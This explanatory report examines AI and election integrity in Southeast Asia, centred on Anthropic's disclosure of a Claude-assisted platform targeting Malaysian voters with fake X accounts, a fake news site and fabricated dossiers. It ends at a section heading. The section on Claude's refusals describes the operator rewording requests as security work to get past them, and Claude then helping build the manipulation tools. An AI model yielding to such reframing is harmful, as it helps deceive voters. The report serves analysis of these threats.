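# AI and election integrity in Southeast Asia after Anthropic's Malaysia disclosure

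## What is an influence operation, and why are Southeast Asian elections exposed to them?

An influence operation is an organised effort to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind it or how many people take part. Governments, political parties, exile movements and private firms all run them. They drew fresh attention in Southeast Asia in September 2026, when Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* described how an operator had used the company's AI model, Claude, to run a commercial election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia.

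### What counts as an influence operation

Anthropic illustrates the idea with a hundred social media accounts that appear to belong to ordinary citizens of one country and all push the same political view over a week. Each post might be a defensible opinion, but readers are deceived because they think a hundred people are posting when one operator runs all the accounts. The content need not be false. Sombatpoonsiri, in *Tackling the Disinformation Ecosystem*, notes that operators in Southeast Asia also use "curated facts", which overlap with disinformation without being simple falsehoods.

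Some operators sell influence operations to clients, a business called influence-as-a-service. Anthropic traced one such network, whose politics changed with the customer, to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency. The network used two of the standard tools, fake accounts and fake news sites. Fake accounts are social media accounts that an operator presents as ordinary people. LKM's network had more than 250 on X for commenting alone, many with AI-generated portraits. Fake news sites are websites that pose as independent newsrooms. The network had about 70, and on 11 September 2025 some of them published nearly identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other, under the bylines of reporters who did not exist.

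Personalised political content, or microtargeting, means messages written for a particular voter or group using data about them. A campaign might send first-time voters in a city seat a message about rents, and rice farmers in the next state one about fertiliser subsidies. Parties often do this under their own names, but it becomes part of an influence operation when the sender hides their identity.

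The same test separates influence operations from open campaigning. Before Indonesia's 2024 presidential election, supporters of Prabowo Subianto could use a campaign website to generate pictures of themselves hiking or on safari with him, as Aiden McIlvaney and Netina Tan recount in Open Forum's *Bots, buzzers and AI-driven campaigning*. The pictures were deepfakes, which are audio, images or video in which AI shows a person saying or doing something they did not, but everybody knew whose campaign it was. A deepfake is one piece of media, whereas an influence operation is the organisation that makes and spreads the material, which need not include deepfakes. LKM, for example, mainly produced rewritten news articles.

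Honest error is harder to tell apart from an influence operation. Researchers usually reserve "disinformation" for falsehoods that people spread on purpose and use "misinformation" where the sharing may be innocent. In a handbook for investigators by Jackson, Smith and colleagues (2022), the Taiwan-based analyst Harpre Ke traces a 2020 rumour that Covid-19 combined SARS and AIDS from a Chinese WeChat page to Facebook groups in English and Indonesian. Somebody replaced the supposed source, doctors in Wuhan, with doctors at a well-known Taiwanese hospital, which looks deliberate. Ke could not tell whether most of the people who passed the rumour on meant to mislead. This is normal, because the claims in a successful operation spread mostly through people who believe them.

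People paid to push political messages online may also believe in them. Researchers on a project that Sombatpoonsiri describes interviewed such people in Indonesia, where they are called "buzzers". They found homemakers, single mothers and party volunteers, who said they also felt a moral duty to defend the country against foreigners. Platforms look for "coordinated inauthentic behaviour", but a real person posting a sincere opinion on someone else's schedule only partly fits that description, because the posting is coordinated but the person and the opinion are authentic.

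### The Breakout Scale

Investigators usually find an operation while it is still running, when nobody can know its effect. Nimmo's *The Breakout Scale*, published by the Brookings Institution in 2020, ranks such operations by how many communities see the content and how many platforms carry it. The scale has six categories and is modelled on tropical storm ratings. A community is a group of like-minded people with a common source of news, such as a Facebook group or the readers of a local paper. Platforms include newspapers and the public statements of celebrities as well as social media.

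| Category | Condition | Example from Nimmo's later chapter in the handbook |
|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, one community | Twitter bots that repeat a single message and retweet only each other |
| Two | Several platforms but one community, or several communities on one platform | Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that posted forged documents on more than 300 platforms and forums and seldom drew a reaction from real users |
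| Three | Several platforms, with several communities on each | Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese operation, once influencers in Hong Kong, Pakistan, Britain and Venezuela picked up its content in late 2020 |
| Four | Mainstream media report the content uncritically | A 2017 *Los Angeles Times* article that embedded two tweets from Russian troll accounts |
| Five | A celebrity or politician amplifies it | Jeremy Corbyn, then UK opposition leader, unveiling trade documents that Secondary Infektion had planted online |
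| Six | It causes a policy response or other concrete action, or poses a credible risk of one | Pakistan summoning the Swiss ambassador over an event that the Indian Chronicles operation had run |

An operator can reach Category Two alone by opening accounts on a second site, but Categories Three to Five require help from outsiders. Real users in unrelated groups can raise an operation to Three, an incautious editor to Four, and a famous person to Five. The original 2020 version also assigned Category Six to any operation that included a call for violence. Nimmo's 2022 chapter counts threats only if the operation shows, in specific detail, the intent and apparent ability to carry them out.

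A large following does not by itself raise an operation's category. A partisan page with thousands of followers who already agree with it stays in Category One. Operations also do not always climb one category at a time. Secondary Infektion went straight from Category Two to Category Five when Corbyn held up its documents. Spamouflage was usually in Category Two but occasionally jumped, as when Venezuela's foreign minister retweeted one of its videos to 1.7 million followers. Nimmo therefore rates individual moments in a long campaign separately. Publicity can also cause a jump, so he suggests that investigators who find a Category Three operation may do best to tell the platforms before the public.

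The Breakout Scale rates an operation's potential impact. An operation that nobody sees has failed, but a large audience does not prove that anyone changed their mind. EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators* (2025) compared six such frameworks and judged that only two, the Breakout Scale and EU DisinfoLab's own index, gave analysts clear instructions for measuring impact. It also placed the Breakout Scale among the frameworks that give more weight to reach than to harm.

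*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026) argues that the scale suits operations that aim to go viral but works poorly for those that don't need wide exposure, such as fake personas that slowly become part of a community. It could also work poorly for personalised political content in elections. Few people see each message and nobody repeats it, so the operation stays in a low category regardless of its effect on readers. Anthropic rated the Malaysian platform Category Two, which is much better evidence of how far its content spread than of what effect it had.

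### Why the region is exposed

Sombatpoonsiri estimates that around 64.3 percent of Southeast Asia's 680 million people, or some 437 million, are active on social media. Large and small parties have followed them onto these platforms. Campaigns can be very short; Malaysia's lasted two weeks in 2022. McIlvaney and Tan point out that governments and platforms usually cannot check claims fast enough to limit the damage before a vote.

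The number of languages in the region makes checking slower. A Malaysian campaign runs in Malay, Mandarin, Tamil and English, and elsewhere in the region people use Indonesian, Thai, Tagalog, Vietnamese, Burmese, Khmer and many smaller languages. According to McIlvaney and Tan, Western platforms lack the infrastructure to monitor harmful content in many of them, and TikTok hired Burmese-speaking moderators only after evidence emerged that Myanmar's military was sponsoring hate speech on the app. This variety used to give some protection against outsiders, who needed fluent writers for every audience, but it gives less now. LKM's network, for example, published in about 20 languages.

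Private messaging is even harder to monitor. On WhatsApp, every forward puts a new copy on the recipient's phone, so deleting the original achieves little. João Guilherme Bastos dos Santos, another contributor to Jackson and colleagues, calculated that under the 256-member group limit of the time, a message could reach at most about 65,500 people in one round if everyone in a full group forwarded it to another full group. Real messages rarely come close to that, but the potential reach explains why WhatsApp appeals to influence operations.

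Southeast Asian elections are also exposed because of a paid campaign industry that is older than generative AI. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, traces Indonesia's buzzers to the 2012 election for governor of Jakarta, when campaign teams combined anonymous accounts with messages from influencers. The practice grew during the 2014 presidential race, and campaigns now pay operators to run hundreds or thousands of accounts that push hashtags, attack critics and change the subject during a crisis.

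Malaysia's equivalent, the cybertroopers, grew out of the March 2008 general election. The governing coalition, Barisan Nasional, fell from 198 seats to 140 and lost its two-thirds majority to an opposition that had used blogs well. UMNO, the coalition's leading party, then organised its own bloggers and commenters to respond. In the Philippines, public relations consultancies began doing similar work around the 2016 presidential election, so the market already had buyers and sellers when AI arrived.

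Sombatpoonsiri reports that Malaysian cybertroopers, often linked to ruling parties, have struggled on TikTok, where copied messages from anonymous accounts do badly against recognisable personalities. AI most obviously multiplies anonymous accounts, which were already ineffective on TikTok, one of the region's most popular apps.

### The election calendar

The table lists the main recent national votes and the next ones due, ordered by the date of the next vote. Governments in parliamentary systems can call elections earlier.

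| Country | Recent national votes | Next due |
|---|---|---|
| Timor-Leste | 19 April 2022 (presidential run-off); 21 May 2023 (parliamentary) | 2027 (presidential) |
| Malaysia | 9 May 2018; 19 November 2022 | By early 2028 |
| Philippines | 9 May 2022 (presidential); 12 May 2025 (midterm) | May 2028 (presidential) |
| Cambodia | 23 July 2023 | 2028 |
| Indonesia | 17 April 2019; 14 February 2024 | 2029 |
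| Thailand | 14 May 2023; 8 February 2026 | 2030 |
| Singapore | 10 July 2020; 3 May 2025 | 2030 |

Myanmar's military staged a vote in phases between 28 December 2025 and 25 January 2026, during a civil war. Vietnam and Laos hold elections under one-party rule, and Brunei has no national elections.

### Malaysia's electoral system and GE16

Malaysia elects its lower house, the Dewan Rakyat, from 222 single-member constituencies. The candidate with the most votes wins the seat, and a government needs 112 seats for a majority. The outcome therefore depends heavily on where the votes fall. In 2013 the opposition won 50.9 percent of the vote but only 89 seats, while Barisan Nasional won 133 seats with 47.4 percent. In 2022 three large coalitions split the vote, and the largest, Anwar Ibrahim's Pakatan Harapan, won only 82 seats. It formed a government with former rivals, including Barisan Nasional.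 Anyone trying to tip a result like that would focus on a limited number of close seats, so data on individual constituencies would be useful to them.

Malaysia's electorate also grew by 42 percent between 2018 and 2022, to 21.2 million, after the country lowered the voting age from 21 to 18 and began registering voters automatically.

Race, religion and royalty, often called the "3R" in Malaysia, are the subjects most likely to cause trouble. The country has a Malay Muslim majority and large Chinese and Indian minorities. The constitution protects the special position of the Malays and makes Islam the religion of the federation, and nine hereditary rulers take turns as king. Parties compete along racial and religious lines, and memories of the deadly racial riots that followed the May 1969 election remain strong. A fabricated insult to a community or a sultan can therefore do more damage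 than a fabricated budget figure.

Malaysia's Election Commission maintains the electoral roll, proposes constituency boundaries, sets nomination and polling dates and runs the vote. The Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC) regulates telecommunications, broadcasting and online content. The MCMC is therefore mainly responsible for dealing with networks of fake accounts, but it answers to a minister whose own party is contesting the election.

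Malaysia's next national vote will be its 16th general election, or GE16. Parliament dissolves automatically when its term ends in December 2027, and an election must follow within 60 days (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia GE16*). Prime Minister Anwar had not called the election by 25 November 2026, when he told reporters that the government had "more than a year left" (Busst, 2026, *Anwar again signals no early polls*). He also suggested a date before or after National Day on 31 August (The Star, 2026, *GE16 likely 'before or after' National Day 2027, says PM Anwar*). Teoh considers October or November 2027 most likely.

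An earlier vote is possible. UMNO, although part of Anwar's government, has been pressing for an early election after Barisan Nasional did well in the Johor and Negeri Sembilan state elections of July and August 2026. The Islamist opposition party PAS has too. On the expected timetable, two more states vote before GE16, Melaka by February 2027 and Sarawak by April. An operator preparing for the national election could practise on these smaller contests first.

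## What did Anthropic report about Malaysia?

On 10 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed an election-manipulation platform that combined voter profiles for all 222 Malaysian parliamentary constituencies, about a thousand fake X accounts, a fake news site called Malaysia Pulse and fabricated dossiers. Anthropic labels the case GTG-84005 and removed the Claude account behind the platform. It did not name a client or tie the platform to GE16 or any other particular vote.

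Anthropic's published account of the case is under a thousand words, so it leaves out many details. The report it appears in also covers cyberattacks and missile guidance software for Yemen's Houthis, according to Bianet's *Turkey-based company linked to Malaysian election influence operation using Claude* (2026). Anthropic could see what the operator asked Claude to do and how Claude responded, but it had to infer who the operator was, and it had only the operator's own figures for the platform's results.

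| Basis of the claim | What rests on it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's observation of the Claude account and of public web pages | The voter data, the software, the operator's requests, Claude's refusals, Malaysia Pulse | Outsiders cannot inspect the account's records |
| Anthropic's inference | The link to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul; the judgement that the content did not spread | Anthropic published its conclusions with little of the reasoning |
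| The operator's own documents and dashboards | The sales description of the platform; the counts of likes and views | Sellers exaggerate, and Anthropic could not verify the counts |

### The constituency profiles

The operator loaded census figures, electoral data and millions of voter records into the platform and used Claude to build a system for targeting voters seat by seat. According to Anthropic, the targeting focused on race, religion and royalty, Malaysia's "3R" subjects.

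A census shows the ethnic and religious make-up of an area, and past election results show how close the seat was. Together they would let an operator choose a different line of attack for a close, mostly Malay rural seat than for a close, mixed urban one.

Anthropic did not explain where the voter records came from or what they contained. A list of names and phone numbers would let an operator contact people individually, but totals by age and district would not. Anthropic also did not publish any message written for a particular constituency. With 21.2 million voters in 222 seats, the average constituency has about 95,000 voters, so a message based on a seat-level profile would be far less specific than one tailored to an individual.

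X offers no way to address an ordinary post to the voters of a single constituency, so the operator would have needed another channel to use the profiles, such as paid advertising, local WhatsApp groups or a party's canvassers. Anthropic reported none of these. There is good evidence that somebody built a targeting system for Malaysian voters, but no published evidence that a targeted message reached any of them.

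### The fake accounts

Anthropic reported "roughly a thousand" fake X accounts in one place and "over 1,000" in another. The operator disguised them as ordinary users before using them, and took further steps to stop X from detecting them. Some reposted and shared the platform's content, but Anthropic said the network was built mainly to inflate engagement figures.

The operator managed the accounts through dashboards built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A user could set how many artificial views to give each account the network was supposed to promote. The dashboards then recorded the likes and views the network had supposedly produced.

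An artificial view raises the view count shown beside a post without showing the message to a voter. The higher count may persuade real readers that the post is popular. Artificial views may also lead X's ranking software to show the post to more people. Anthropic did not report that either happened.

The network's thousand accounts would come to only four or five per seat if spread over 222 constituencies, too few to imitate local opinion across the country. They would be better suited to making a few prominent accounts look busier.

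It is unclear how Anthropic counted the accounts. The company may have found them on X, or it may have taken the total from the operator's software, in which case some could have been inactive or already suspended. Anthropic included fake accounts in the technical indicators it published with the case, so other investigators can check at least those.

### Malaysia Pulse

Somebody registered the domain for Malaysia Pulse on 10 May 2026, four months before the disclosure and shortly before the Johor and Negeri Sembilan state elections. The site presented itself as an independent Malaysian newsroom. According to Anthropic, its software collected articles from real Malaysian news outlets, used Claude to rewrite each one several times and published the results under the names of invented reporters.

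The site also republished material from the Chinese state outlets Xinhua and CGTN, Russia's Sputnik and RIA, and the Moscow-based network TV BRICS. It removed the attribution each time, so a reader could mistake a Xinhua article for the work of a Malaysian journalist.

This does not show that Russia or China directed the site, and Anthropic did not claim that they did. An operator trying to fill a news site cheaply might copy state media because they publish so much. The effect on readers is the same either way, because they cannot tell that a government produced the article.

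Most of the Malaysia Pulse content that Anthropic described was rewritten news, and much of it may have been accurate. Routine stories can still serve an influence operation by making a site look established and giving fake accounts something to share. A false story would then be more believable on the site, although Anthropic gave no example of the site publishing one.

Anthropic also linked the operation to a YouTube channel that had posted one video. It did not report how many articles or visitors Malaysia Pulse had, although it counted almost 9,000 articles in the LKM case.

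### The dossiers

The operator used Claude to work on documents that resembled intelligence reports and contained allegations against an opposition politician and several civil-society organisations. Anthropic did not name any of them.

In its summary of the case, Anthropic called the allegations "entirely made up by the actors". In its list of findings, it made the narrower claim that Claude's own research could find no corroboration for allegations against named individuals. Failing to find corroboration does not prove an allegation false. Anthropic may have had better evidence, such as a request from the operator for Claude to invent a claim, but it did not publish any.

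Anthropic also did not report that anyone outside the operation had received a dossier. A dossier could do harm without going viral if an operator passed it to one newspaper editor or police officer. That would not appear in public posts, so the absence of a visible leak is only weak evidence that the dossiers stayed unused.

### How far the content spread

Anthropic rated the operation Category Two on the Breakout Scale because the content appeared on several platforms but, as far as the company could find, had not spread to authentic communities. Koh (2026) summarised this as no sign of significant traction in *Turkish firm offered AI-driven 'political ops' tool targeting Malaysia, Anthropic finds*.

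The rating is plausible for a four-month-old site and a YouTube channel with one video, but it is hard to check because Anthropic did not explain how it looked for authentic engagement or publish figures on it. Readers also cannot tell from the rating whether the product was poor or whether Anthropic removed the account before the operator had used it much. Anthropic did not say when the account was opened or closed.

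### The million views and the regulator's contract

Anthropic's most politically sensitive finding was a request, made in support of Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim, for one million artificial views on his account.

The request does not show who commissioned it. It could have been a paying client, a supporter acting alone, or a salesperson preparing a demonstration for potential customers. The request also does not show that Anwar or anybody in his office knew about it, since people can buy fake views for someone else's account without asking.

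It is also uncertain whether the network delivered the views. If the thousand accounts had been the only source, each would have had to supply a thousand views on average. One of the operator's dashboards recorded figures in the millions, but for the account of a "senior Malaysian government official" whom Anthropic did not identify. Anthropic could not verify those figures, which came from the operator's own tools. Together, the request and the dashboard do not establish that the prime minister received a million fake views.

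12punto's *Anthropic’ten Türkiye bağlantılı seçim manipülasyonu iddiası* (2026) reports that Anthropic found no evidence that Anwar, his party or the Malaysian government had ordered the operation. Anthropic made no such statement about Malaysia, and neither accused the government of ordering the operation nor cleared it. The Turkish news site may have confused the case with that of LKM's network, for which Anthropic did write that it had found no evidence of direction by any government.

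The operator also pursued a contract with the MCMC, Malaysia's communications regulator. Anthropic found no evidence that this succeeded, though it could see what the operator did with Claude but not the regulator's purchasing records. CNA's *AI firm Anthropic says it disrupted election manipulation operation targeting voters* (2026) went slightly further and described the pursuit as unsuccessful.

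The MCMC denied taking part in any of the activities or dealings Anthropic described and said they were outside its mandate (Haizan, 2026, *Laporan Anthropic*). Both accounts could be true, since the operator might have approached the regulator and been ignored, or prepared a proposal and never sent it.

An approach to the regulator would make commercial sense, because the platform posed as a supplier of defensive cyber intelligence and tools against disinformation, which a communications regulator could have an ordinary reason to buy. A sales pitch need not have mentioned fake accounts. Anthropic did not disclose what the operator was offering.

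These details suggest that the operation favoured the government. The operator wanted to promote the prime minister, kept figures on a senior official's account, prepared allegations against an opposition politician and sought business from a state body. The published evidence is equally consistent with a company working for somebody in or near the government and with a company that had no such client and was building samples to win one.

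### What Claude refused

Anthropic reported that Claude refused or partly refused the operator's requests at several points. For example, Claude identified one of the fabricated dossiers as material for political defamation, and it objected to language that explicitly evoked a psychological operation.

The operator responded by negotiating milder wording and kept building towards the same capability. Anthropic did not publish the exchanges, so readers cannot tell how many requests Claude refused or how much the operator had to concede to get the others accepted. Claude still did much of the work. It helped build the targeting system and the software for the fake accounts, rewrote the articles and helped revise the dossiers.

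The platform's cover story suggests one reason rewording might succeed. Software that monitors a thousand suspicious accounts for a government client has a lot in common with software that runs a thousand fake ones. Both need a database of accounts, a way to track their posts and a dashboard of results. If an operator breaks the work into small programming tasks and describes them in the language of security research, most of the individual requests need not look like election manipulation. A dossier accusing a named politician is harder to disguise, and Claude recognised one as defamatory.

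The operation continued despite the refusals. Anthropic found the account through its internal detection systems and removed it. The company used the technical traces it recovered to map the rest of the platform.

### The link to BBS and the company's denial

Anthropic reported "clear links" between the platform and BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, and said the company sold access to it. The operator's documentation advertised a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem". That phrase is a sales slogan and poor evidence of what the product could do.

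Anthropic did not explain what the links were. It gave more detail about some other operations in the same report, such as the Iranian accounts that it tied to state institutions partly through branded document footers. For the Malaysian platform, it published a list of domains, server addresses and code repositories, one or more of which may have led to BBS. It published no invoice, price or customer name to support the statement that the company was selling access.

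BBS rejected the allegation the day after the disclosure, in a Turkish-language statement on its LinkedIn page. Malaysiakini's *Istanbul tech firm rejects claims it abused Claude AI* (2026) reported the statement's contents on 15 September. The company denied any "involvement, knowledge, or approval" in relation to the activities Anthropic described. It said it was conducting an internal review, partly to establish whether somebody, possibly people previously associated with the company, had used its name or digital assets without its knowledge. BBS said that once it had initial concrete findings, it would file a criminal complaint against those responsible with the chief public prosecutor's office and begin legal action.

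Malaysiakini also checked the company's ownership in Turkey's trade registry gazette, which lists two Turkish nationals with 50 percent each. The entry shows no Malaysian or state shareholder, but it does not identify the company's customers.

The denial is compatible with much of what Anthropic found. If a former employee or partner had used the company's servers, code or name, an investigator would see real links to BBS even though its owners had approved nothing. But the denial contradicts Anthropic's statement that BBS itself sold access to the platform.

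The denial also calls for caution. BBS would probably have denied the allegation whether or not it was true, and it offered no evidence for its version. It also denied any involvement before it had finished its review of what had happened. The owners could honestly say at once that they had not known about the platform, but they could not yet have known whether any of their staff had worked on it.

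*Anthropic’ten Türk şirketine seçim manipülasyonu suçlaması*, a report by the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, includes a different explanation from the company, which attributed the accusation to a similarity of names. This fits badly with the LinkedIn statement, because if Anthropic had confused BBS with another firm, BBS would have little reason to suspect its own former associates. The inconsistency may only reflect a hurried response, and no public evidence supported either explanation.

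Anthropic's attribution deserves some weight because the company had access to the operator's account and named a specific business that could publicly dispute the claim. But it is one company's conclusion, and Anthropic has not published most of the evidence for it. The attribution is much less certain than the finding that somebody used Claude to build the platform.

### Whether anyone else has confirmed the network

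Officials had not confirmed the network by late November 2026. The MCMC was still seeking information about the foreign-linked operation, which The Star's *MCMC seeks details from Anthropic over alleged AI use in political manipulation* (2026) called "alleged". On 23 November the deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, told parliament that the MCMC had made no further progress because it was waiting for Anthropic to reply (Morden, 2026, *No progress in AI political influence probe as MCMC awaits Anthropic response*).

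The news coverage in Malaysia, Singapore and Turkey does not independently confirm Anthropic's account either. Reporters obtained responses from the regulator and from BBS, but they took their descriptions of the platform from Anthropic's report.

Independent investigators could use the published indicators to look for the fake accounts, check who had hosted Malaysia Pulse and compare its articles with the originals. X could also check whether one operator controlled the accounts, because it holds their login records. Neither could tell from this evidence what the operator had asked Claude to do. Anthropic holds the records of those requests, as well as the best available evidence on the million views, the approach to the regulator and the refusals.

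## What did The Guardian and other coverage conclude for the region?

Most coverage of Anthropic's disclosure was about Malaysia. The wider argument, that AI makes influence operations cheap and so endangers elections across Southeast Asia, has to be pieced together from that coverage and from earlier writing on the region. Searches found neither The Guardian's October 2026 analysis nor a dated report of its contents, so this section does not draw on that analysis.

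### From one platform to a general warning

The strongest warning came within two days of the disclosure, from the youth wing of the Malaysian Chinese Association (MCA), a Barisan Nasional party. It called the operation a threat to electoral integrity ahead of GE16, according to The Straits Times' *AI influence operation targeting voters a threat to Malaysia, says MCA* (2026). It wanted a joint investigation and stronger laws against using AI for electoral manipulation. Koh, writing the same day, treated the case as a sign of ongoing efforts to manipulate what Malaysians read, but a single case can't establish that.

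Azalina Othman Said, a government minister, was more careful. She warned that many comments on social media may come from AI bots and need not reflect what most people think. The summary published with The Straits Times' *‘Many comments don’t mean many people’* (2026) added that there was no evidence of an effect on an election. On the same day, the newspaper also carried a warning of a threat to the next election. The two are compatible, but readers could easily take the warning of a threat as evidence of an effect.

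Azalina also wanted to know who was behind the operation, who had financed it and whose interests it served, according to Malaysiakini's *Azalina urges fair probe after Anthropic exposes Malaysia influence operation* (2026). The financing matters because evidence that somebody paid for the platform would show demand for this kind of product in Malaysia, but if nobody did, the case shows only that a seller could afford to build one.

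Aliran, a Malaysian civil-society group, took up the case on 17 October by posting a video on AI-powered influence campaigns. The introduction to Aliran's *AI-powered influence campaigns* (2026) asks how vulnerable Malaysia is to AI-enabled election manipulation and what the country should do about it. The first question needs a separate answer because the existence of a platform does not show how vulnerable its targets are.

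Four days later, during a budget debate in Parliament, opposition MP Wan Saiful Wan Jan raised the allegation that somebody had tried to generate fake support for Prime Minister Anwar. Sheik Mazrul reported in *Amirudin dodges call for Anwar to address fake social media support allegations* (2026) that Amirudin Shari, a vice-president of Anwar's party, declined to say whether Anwar should respond and left the explaining to "the parties involved". Amirudin warned about AI and called for guidelines, but did not discuss who had asked for a million views.

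News outlets also differed in how firmly they stated the basic facts. The headline of Tjekdet's *AI-chatbot blev misbrugt til at sprede politisk propaganda* (2026), an AFP story on a Danish fact-checking site, states outright that an AI chatbot was misused to spread political propaganda. The introduction calls the use "alleged", a word that fits the question of who ran the operation better than whether it happened.

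Claims about the region as a whole come from work that predates the disclosure. The Lowy Institute's *ASEAN isn't yet ready* argues that Southeast Asia's diversity leaves it unusually exposed to disinformation from AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. *Digital influence vectors in Malaysia* (2026), from the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation, describes Malaysia as an attractive and potentially vulnerable target because its people use social media heavily and belong to several ethnic groups.

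Anthropic's account could not have influenced either work, which counts in their favour, but both were largely about other threats. The Lowy Institute wrote about autonomous agents, and the Friedrich Naumann Foundation wrote largely about campaigns run by the Chinese state. By Anthropic's account, the Malaysian platform was a commercial product that people operated with AI assistance.

### The argument in five premises

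Put together, the coverage and the earlier work suggest this argument:

1. AI cuts the cost of fake accounts.
2. AI cuts the cost of fake news sites.
3. AI cuts the cost of personalised political content.
4. Southeast Asian electorates are easy to reach with such material.
5. Cheaper operations mean more of them, and more harm to elections.

This argument is a reconstruction from several sources. A photo caption in The Straits Times report on the MCA contains a rough version of the first two premises, that AI "now allows for" numerous fake X accounts and fabricated news outlets. The third premise is based on the voter-targeting system, which CNA prominently covered. The fourth comes from the Lowy Institute and the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, and MCA Youth's warning about GE16 relies on something like the fifth.

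Researchers had been predicting the first half of the fifth premise for some time. *Cheap Tricks*, by Graphika, a company that investigates online influence campaigns, summarises a forecast that AI will lead to more actors, more outsourcing and larger campaigns that are harder to discover. A platform that a technology company sells to political clients would fit the outsourcing prediction, but it is only one example, and political clients in Southeast Asia were already outsourcing this work before generative AI.

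Deepfakes are a separate matter, although some of the coverage conflates the two. The Star's *Election deepfakes now ‘dangerously accessible’, says cyber consumer group* (2026) cites the Malaysia Cyber Consumer Association's claim that a smartphone and a 15-second audio clip are enough to make a convincing fake video of a candidate. Fulcrum's *Two Anwars on the ballot* discusses the risk of a misleading synthetic clip going viral in the last 48 hours before polling. Such a clip might do damage without fake accounts or voter data. The Malaysian platform relied mainly on other methods, so it is poor evidence for or against the danger of deepfakes.

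### How far the Malaysian case supports the premises

The first three premises are comparisons. To show that AI cut the cost of something, one needs to know what it cost with AI and what it would have cost without. Anthropic calls this kind of comparison "uplift", meaning how much more harm an actor causes with AI than without it, and assesses it by speed, scale and depth. But it published no price for the Malaysian platform, so although the case can show which jobs AI took over, it cannot show how much money AI saved.

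The evidence that AI reduces labour is most direct for fake news sites. Claude rewrote the articles for Malaysia Pulse. Before language models, a person had to rewrite them or the site had to run obvious copies, so it is reasonable to conclude that AI reduced the labour in each article, even without a figure. The reduction would have been smaller for material from Chinese and Russian state media if the site simply reprinted it.

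The case only partly supports the claim about fake accounts. AI probably made the software for managing them cheaper. But a network also needs accounts that X will accept and not suspend, and a language model cannot supply phone numbers or a believable account history. Operators can get these without AI. For example, the Friedrich Naumann Foundation describes Chinese operators hijacking and repurposing dormant profiles. The price of accounts may therefore not have fallen as much as the price of software and posts.

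The case only illustrates how AI could personalise political content. AI could write 222 versions of a message, one for each constituency, more cheaply than a team of copywriters could, but it is unknown whether this operator ever used it that way.

The Malaysian case provides little evidence that Southeast Asian electorates are easy to reach, and its Category Two rating is, if anything, slight evidence against it. CNA's investigation *AI-generated women are spreading disinformation about Singapore on TikTok* (2026) provides better evidence. It found about 500 videos with false or misleading claims about Singapore or Malaysia, with more than 3 million views in total, or roughly 6,000 per video. This suggests that such material can find an audience, although view counts do not show how many viewers were voters in either country.

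The argument about Malaysia is also harder to apply to the whole region. Indonesia and the Philippines elect their presidents by nationwide vote, so profiles of individual constituencies would be less useful to an operator there. Fake accounts and fake news sites would be easier to reuse there.

*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) examines how gaps in training data for African languages may affect both influence operations and the defences against them. The same could be true of Khmer or Burmese. A model that writes a language badly creates less convincing fake citizens, but it is probably also worse at helping moderators spot them. So the ethnic and linguistic diversity that the Lowy Institute and the Friedrich Naumann Foundation treat as a weakness may sometimes hinder influence operations.

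### Why lower costs need not mean more harm

Even if the first four premises are all true, the fifth doesn't follow, because it depends on several other things that none of them covers.

Lower costs produce more operations only if cost was holding people back, which may not have been true of large parties. Open Forum notes that thousands of bots flooded Twitter with anti-opposition messages during Malaysia's 2018 election, well before ChatGPT. A party that could already afford this might spend less as costs fall, or the seller might keep the savings. Cheap AI seems more likely to matter for those who could not pay before, such as a small party or a candidate for a single state seat. A change in who buys these services would be evidence of this, but one platform with no known customer cannot show such a change.

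Counting disclosures won't answer the question either. Anthropic's September report covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, all involving its own models. If next year's report has more cases, that could mean more operations, better detection or more people using Claude. If it has fewer, operators may have moved to open-weight models, whose use no developer monitors.

More operations would not necessarily reach more people. Voters have limited time to read about politics, and a thousand new posts compete for it with each other and with everyone else's. Rival operations may also partly cancel out if both sides can afford them. This is less reassuring in a close seat, where one side might be better organised and a few hundred votes might decide the result.

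What counts as harm also matters. A fake account might change somebody's vote, but a dossier can damage a politician's reputation without changing any votes, and a flood of fake comments can make people distrust real ones. Azalina's advice shows how this distrust could arise, since people who learn that many comments come from bots may dismiss genuine critics as bots, which would suit any government facing criticism. She seems to have seen the risk, since she also urged Malaysians to respect factual criticism. Each harm needs its own evidence, because a study of vote choice would miss the other two.

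People sometimes cite widespread concern as a reason to accept the fifth premise. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't panic yet*, a review of the evidence on generative AI and elections, cites an eight-country survey in which 84 percent of respondents worried about AI-made fakes. In a large survey of AI researchers, 79 percent were significantly or extremely concerned about large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Neither survey measured an effect on an election, though the researchers' view deserves some weight as a forecast, particularly of what the technology will be able to do.

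More capable technology might eventually make the fifth premise easier to defend. Schroeder and colleagues worry about "AI swarms", groups of AI agents that would persist, coordinate and adapt to run an influence operation. They report no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are doing this at scale, although the components are becoming more accessible. They also distinguish swarms from centrally managed networks of fake personas. The Malaysian platform, with its dashboards and human operator, looks much more like one of these networks, so it does not prove that swarms are already in use.

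Malaysia could get better evidence by studying smaller elections first. In *Preparing for election campaigns in the age of AI*, Zainul (2026) proposed in June that the country observe how campaigns used AI-generated content in state elections and refine its response before the general election. This would be slower than the immediate action MCA Youth wanted in September, but Malaysia could do both. The coming votes in Melaka and Sarawak still offer a chance to try Zainul's approach.

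## How much cheaper does AI make fake accounts and fake news sites?

AI makes it much cheaper to write an influence operation's content, including the articles on a fake news site, but it has far less effect on the price of fake accounts.

| Part of the operation | What the operator pays for | Effect of AI on the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | People to write posts, replies and articles | Large reduction |
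| Accounts | Phone numbers, internet addresses, replacements for suspended accounts | Small reduction, mostly from AI-made portraits and biographies |
| Websites | Domain names, hosting, design, a steady supply of articles | Large reduction for articles, little for the rest |
| Management | Software, instructions, supervision of staff | Probably a large reduction, but without public figures |
| Distribution | Advertising, influencers, the time it takes to build a following | Little or no demonstrated reduction |

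### The cost of a post

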